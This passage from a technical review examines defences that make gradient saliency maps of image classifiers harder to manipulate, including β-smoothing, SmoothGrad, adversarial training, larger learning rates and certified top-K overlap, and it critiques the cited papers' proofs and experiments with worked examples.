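Dombrowski and colleagues propose $\beta$-smoothing, which computes the heatmap on a copy of the network in which a softplus with a small $\beta$ replaces every ReLU. The original network still makes the prediction, so accuracy doesn't change. Their curvature bound is proportional to $\beta$, so lowering $\beta$ limits how much an attacker can change the gradient's direction. They found that a $\beta$ of about 1 works well.

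For the earlier score $x_1+3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-0.5)$, moving $x_2$ from 0.45 to 0.55 changes the normalised gradient map from $(1,\,0)$ to $(0.25,\,0.75)$. If a softplus with $\beta=1$ replaces the ReLU, the same step changes the map only from $(0.41,\,0.59)$ to $(0.39,\,0.61)$.

SmoothGrad, the average of the maps of many noisy copies of an image, has a similar effect. For a network with a single unit, $S(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w^\top x)$, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the two methods are the same:

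$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[\nabla S(x-\varepsilon)\big]=\nabla\,\mathrm{softplus}_{\beta/\|w\|}(w^\top x)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and its component $t$ along $w$ has the density $\beta/(e^{\beta t/2}+e^{-\beta t/2})^2$. The ReLU's gradient is $w$ when the unit is on and zero when it is off, so the average gradient over the noise is $w$ times the probability that the unit is on for a noisy copy of the input. For this noise, that probability is exactly the slope of the softplus.

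The density is close to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $1.74/\beta$ (the paper calls this figure a variance). A softplus with a sharpness of 1 corresponds to noise of about 1.74 for a unit whose weight vector has length 1, but only 0.17 for a unit whose weight vector has length 10. These lengths vary within a deep network, so no single noise level matches a given $\beta$. The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, although Dombrowski and colleagues found that the two methods produce similar-looking maps for them.

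The methods differ more in how much computation they need. β-smoothing takes one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad takes one of each for every noisy copy of the input and typically uses 10 to 50 copies.

Dombrowski and colleagues first tested the defences on images they had manipulated to change the ordinary heatmap. Lowering $\beta$ brought back the original explanation for all six methods they studied, and so did adding more noise in SmoothGrad. This is a weak test, because the attack wasn't designed for the smoothed map. When they then attacked the smoothed maps directly, both kinds were still much more robust than the unsmoothed maps, and about equally so, but the paper gives these results only as plots.

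### Whether a smoothed map explains the deployed network

One objection to smoothed maps is that they explain a different function from the one that made the prediction. How serious this is depends on the method.

SmoothGrad uses only the deployed network and averages its gradients over noisy copies of the image. This average equals the gradient of the network's average score over the copies, so the map shows how the network responds across a neighbourhood of the image. A doctor choosing where to take a biopsy arguably needs this information. This reasoning fails if the noise is so strong that the network no longer recognises the copies.

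β-smoothing takes its gradients from a network that nobody deployed, and that network can be very different. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, replaced the ReLUs of a trained ResNet-50 with softplus. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, its accuracy fell from 77% to 10%, which is no better than guessing. The heatmaps became almost perfectly stable, but they explained a function that couldn't do the task. A vision transformer lost less, falling from 67% to 59%.

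So the objection holds for β-smoothing unless the tester shows that the two networks agree. It makes sense to classify the test images with both networks, report how often they choose the same class, and raise $\beta$ until they nearly always do. A second check is to cover the pixels that the smoothed map highlights and measure how much the deployed network's score drops. SmoothGrad needs this check too, because it had low fidelity in the comparison by Kiourti and colleagues.

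Another option is to train the softplus network from the start and deploy it, so that the prediction and the heatmap come from the same function. In the same experiments, this lowered accuracy by 2 points on the ResNet-50 and 4 on the transformer.

### Why adversarial training makes heatmaps sparse

Adversarial training was introduced to protect predictions, but it also changes heatmaps. The gradient maps of adversarially trained networks have a few bright areas on a dark background, while those of ordinary networks look noisy.

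Much of this comes from the L1 norm. As derived earlier, the worst perturbation within an L-infinity budget raises the loss by about $\epsilon\|\nabla_xL\|_1$, so training on attacked images acts roughly like ordinary training with an L1 penalty on the input gradient. Such a penalty favours gradients with few nonzero entries. For example, suppose a linear score must reach 1 on the input $(1,\,0.5)$, which both the weights $(1,\,0)$ and $(0.8,\,0.4)$ achieve. The first pair has the smaller L1 norm (1 against 1.2), and the second has the smaller L2 norm (0.89 against 1). An L1 penalty therefore concentrates the weight on the stronger input, while an L2 penalty spreads it over both.

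Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, extend the argument to other norms. If the attacker has a separate L2 budget for each patch of the image, the penalty becomes the sum of the patches' gradient lengths. This penalty makes whole patches go dark and should leave the bright areas better connected. They prefer this to removing weak pixels from a finished map, which reduced the map's fidelity by over 82% in their example.

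The paper's formula for the penalty multiplies by the correct class's probability $p_y$ when it should divide. For cross-entropy, the penalty on the map of $p_y$ is $\epsilon\|\nabla_xp_y\|_1/p_y$, so it is stronger on images the network is unsure about, not weaker as the paper's formula implies.

These derivations assume a small budget and a nearly linear loss. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a more precise result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes. The amount of data and the number of hidden units go to infinity, while the budget and the weight decay shrink to zero at matching rates. The trained networks then approach (along a subsequence) a classifier $f$ that has the lowest possible expected loss and, among all such classifiers, minimises

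$$\int\|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,d\mu(x)+\alpha\,[f]$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of the data, $[f]$ measures how large the network's weights have to be, and $\alpha$ is the limiting ratio of weight decay to budget. Among equally accurate classifiers, adversarial training thus favors one whose gradients have a small average L1 norm. The theorem covers a close variant of adversarial training that matches the standard form only for certain losses, which don't include cross-entropy.

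Their experiments suggest that the effect extends to deep networks. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different budgets and examined existing ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet. Larger budgets lowered the average L1 norm and increased the share of gradient entries below a fixed threshold. That share also rises if every entry shrinks by the same factor, which leaves the normalised heatmap unchanged, so it is weak evidence on its own. However, Hoyer sparsity, which compares the L1 and L2 norms and does not depend on overall scale, also increased with the budget. Neither weight decay nor adversarial training with an L2 budget increased Hoyer sparsity, as expected from the explanation.

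Adversarial training usually loses some clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, though, training with a small perturbation budget made the gradients sparser and left accuracy about the same as with ordinary training.

### Sparse maps are not necessarily stable

An L1 penalty limits the size of the gradient, but a heatmap is stable only if the gradient's direction stays the same from one image to the next. In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) compared an ordinary MNIST network with one adversarially trained to protect its labels. Under an attack on the heatmap, 57.3% of the pixels in the top quarter stayed there on the ordinary network and 58.5% on the adversarially trained one, compared with 25% expected by chance. The adversarially trained network's heatmaps looked better but were hardly any harder to manipulate.

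The attack had an L2 budget of 10. If the pixels run from 0 to 1, this is very large, enough to change every pixel of a digit by 0.36. Adversarial training might help more at smaller budgets, as the figures from Mehrpanah and colleagues below suggest.

Training can also target heatmap attacks directly, for example by minimising

$$L(x,y)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}D\big(R(x),R(x+\delta)\big)$$

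where $R$ is the heatmap, $D$ measures the change in it, and $\lambda$ sets how much stability counts. Levine and colleagues trained a network against heatmap attacks and report an overlap of over 80% under the same attack. The main cost is computing time, because the heatmap attack has to run again for every batch.

### Penalties and learning rates

Penalising the gradient or its curvature avoids searching for a perturbation. Mehrpanah and colleagues compared several such methods with training at a larger learning rate, which takes less computation. They call the use of a larger learning rate implicit curvature regularisation.

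Training with a large learning rate might make heatmaps harder to manipulate because it can't settle in a sharply curved minimum. In gradient descent on a parabola with curvature $a$, each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\eta a$, so training diverges if $\eta a$ exceeds 2. This is curvature with respect to the weights, while heatmaps depend on curvature with respect to the pixels, but the two are related because the first layer multiplies weights by pixels. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that a larger learning rate lowers the expected input curvature near the end of training, provided that the loss is smooth and a ratio between the layers' activations, weights and gradients doesn't fall as the learning rate rises.

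They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) from scratch on Imagenette. For each image, they searched for the perturbation that most changed the direction of the gradient map, with a penalty for changing the output. The sensitivity in the table ranges from 0, if the map's direction can't change, to 2, if it can reverse.

| Method | Accuracy, ResNet-50 / ViT | Sensitivity, ResNet-50 / ViT | Training cost |
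|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77% / 67% | 0.61 / 0.11 | Standard |
| Softplus from the start | 75% / 63% | 0.10 / 0.07 | Standard |
| Softplus after training | 10% / 59% | 0.00 / 0.06 | Standard |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% / 74% | 0.11 / 0.08 | About four times standard |
| Adversarial training | 78% / 68% | 0.21 / 0.08 | A second backward pass |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% / 66% | 0.30 / 0.10 | A second backward pass |
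| Larger learning rate | 83% / 73% | 0.10 / 0.07 | Standard |

Sharpness-aware minimisation trains on the worst small change to the weights, much as adversarial training uses the worst small change to the image. A sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to a turn of about 36 degrees, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees. On the ResNet-50, the larger learning rate was as effective as the gradient penalty, with a quarter of the computation and one point less accuracy. The transformer's sensitivity was already low, so there was little to reduce.

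The result is less certain because part of the gain may simply come from better training. The paper's table lists no tuned settings for ordinary training, while every other method had at least its learning rate tuned.

The attack may also have missed perturbations. Mehrpanah and colleagues explain log-probabilities instead of logits, so that the second derivatives of a ReLU network aren't zero and they can skip the softplus substitution. But this curvature comes from the softmax, as it does with maps of a class probability, and doesn't indicate where the next ReLU will switch. It also nearly vanishes when the network is very confident, so a more confident network could appear more stable than it is. A stronger test would repeat the attack through a softplus copy and measure the result on the original network.

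### Heatmaps made from attention weights

A vision transformer divides the image into patches and computes attention weights, which set how much information each patch takes from the others. Some heatmaps display these weights directly, and a larger learning rate can make these heatmaps less stable.

Softmax makes the patch weights add up to 1. An attacker can hardly change them if they are forced to be nearly equal. But if the network can put all the weight on one patch, the attacker may be able to move it to another, which changes the weights by $\sqrt2$ in the L2 norm. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that the weights can change more when the network can concentrate its attention more. Larger learning rates allow more concentration, so they make the maps more vulnerable.

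To test their explanation, Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced softmax with kernelised attention, which passes the vectors being compared through an activation function and doesn't normalise the attention weights. With GELU, a smooth activation function, a larger learning rate made the attention maps more stable, but the result depended strongly on the activation function. Existing pre-trained weights also no longer fit the modified network. The researchers present the change as a test, not as a finished defence.

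### Training the network to look at the right place

A stable heatmap can still show that the network relies on the background. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, therefore train for both stability and location. Their loss adds three terms to ordinary cross-entropy:

- A stability term penalises differences between the clean and attacked images, both in their predicted probabilities and in their Grad-CAM maps.
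- A guidance term pulls the Grad-CAM map towards a reference map, which is simply a grey-scale copy of the image.
- A regularisation term uses blends of two images from the same class and keeps the maps small.

The attacked images come from PGD attacks on the label. Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on eight sets of photographs and tested them with 10 PGD steps and a budget of 0.02. Accuracy under attack was 98.2% on Caltech101 and 55.7% on LabelMe, compared with 38.5% and 4.2% for ordinary training. Accuracy on clean images was at most about one percentage point lower than with ordinary training. They report 16% more training time per epoch, but this can't be relative to ordinary training if each batch needs a 10-step attack.

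The benefit of guidance is much less clear. Removing the guidance term raised accuracy under attack on five datasets, lowered it on two and left it unchanged on one. With guidance, removing the highlighted region reduced the predicted probability more on four datasets and less on the other four, and the highlighted region alone supported the prediction less well on six of the eight. A grey-scale copy is also an odd guide, since it steers the network towards bright areas even when the object is dark, such as a black dog on a white floor. Masks drawn by people improved accuracy on photographs from unfamiliar sources.

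None of these tests attacked the heatmap. Chen and colleagues show stable Grad-CAM maps for three example images under attacks on the label, which is little evidence that the maps would withstand an attack aimed at them. Any training term that acts on the map may also teach the network to display the desired map without changing what it relies on. Heo and colleagues used this kind of term to produce misleading heatmaps.

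### Certified overlap between heatmaps

A certificate proves that a heatmap is stable under every perturbation up to a stated size, which a failed attack can't prove. Levine and colleagues describe an earlier certificate by Lee and others, which computes the distance from an image to the nearest point where a ReLU switches on or off. Within that distance, the gradient map can't change. In the example $x_1+3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-0.5)$ with $x_2=0.45$, the ReLU switches at $x_2=0.5$, so the distance is 0.05.

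Their own method certifies how many of the top $K$ values must remain in the top $K$. It works for any network:

1. Add normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image and compute the gradient map.
2. Set the largest values, for example the top 10%, to 1 and the rest to 0.
3. Repeat with fresh noise and average the results.

The result, Sparsified SmoothGrad, shows how often each value ranks near the top. For any perturbation with an L2 norm of at most $\rho$, a value with average $z$ is certain to stay at least as high as every value whose original average was no more than

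$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(z)-\frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\Big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\rho=0.03$ and $\sigma=0.15$, a value that was near the top in 90% of the noisy copies stays above every value that was there in less than 81%.

Suppose $K=10$, and the seventh-highest average is 0.90 and the thirteenth-highest is 0.80. Then at least seven of the top ten must remain. If only six did, at least one newcomer would have originally ranked fourteenth or lower, and at least one of the original top seven would have dropped out. This can't happen, because each of the original top seven is certain to stay at least as high as anything originally ranked thirteenth or lower.

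Estimating the averages from a limited number of copies adds an error that the certificate must allow for twice. With 50 copies of a 224-by-224 colour image, the error is 0.395 at 95% confidence, which makes the certificate useless. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies, which reduced the error to 0.031. Allowing for this smaller error still lowers the threshold in the example from 0.81 to about 0.73, and the certificate for seven values no longer holds. Plain SmoothGrad gave practically no guarantee even with 8,192 copies.

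On ImageNet, Levine and colleagues certified overlap only for perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 0.03, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Within that limit, an attacker can change at most 58 of the 150,528 values in an 8-bit image by one level each. Changing every value by 8 levels gives an L2 norm of about 12, which is 400 times as large. The certificate therefore does not cover the budgets used in the published attacks.

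The classifier keeps its accuracy, but the method needs thousands of gradient computations per image, and its map shows how often a value ranks highly, not how strong it is. Levine and colleagues also adapted an attack to a differentiable version of the method, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. This version was much more robust than SmoothGrad and about as robust as averaging squared gradients, which has no useful certificate. But they used a transfer attack, computing the perturbations on a separately trained softplus network. An attack through a softplus copy of the actual network might well be stronger.

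### Bounds on the ranking of features

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, give bounds on rankings for use in training, not for certifying individual images. They argue that distances between maps can be misleading. In one of their examples, of two altered maps, the one closer to the original kept only 36% of its top 50 pixels, while the more distant one kept 92%.

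They therefore look at the gap $h$ between the importance of a top feature $i$ and a lower-ranked feature $j$. The thickness $\Theta$ is the average gap along a straight line from the image to a perturbed one. For an L2 budget of $\epsilon$, they state that

$$h-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\|H_i-H_j\|_2\;\le\;\Theta\;\le\;h+\epsilon\,(L_i+L_j)$$

where $H_i$ is the gradient of feature $i$'s importance at the original image and $L_i$ is the largest norm this gradient reaches within the budget. Their training method, R2ET, widens the gaps between the top features and the rest and penalises the Hessian. It needs two backward passes for each evaluation and no search for a perturbation.

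The lower bound is weaker than the title suggests. Two features can change places even when the average gap between them is positive. For example, a gap that falls steadily from 1 to −0.5 has an average of 0.25. The bound as printed can also fail, because it uses $H_i$ and $H_j$ only at the original image. For the score $x_1-x_1^3/3$, the gap between $x_1$ and an unused second input is $1-x_1^2$. At $x_1=0$ the gap is 1 and its gradient is zero, so the bound gives a thickness of at least 1 for any budget. But the average gap between $x_1=0$ and $x_1=1$ is only 2/3.

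Another theorem sets an upper limit on the number of steps an attacker needs to reverse the first pair of features or find that the attack has failed. An upper limit doesn't guarantee that an attack will take long.

The case for R2ET therefore rests on its experiments, which include an attack aimed at the ranking itself, the right test for this defence. That attack manipulated the maps more effectively than attacks on distance did. Chen, Guo and colleagues report that R2ET resisted it better than Hessian penalties alone or adversarial training, while keeping the model's accuracy.
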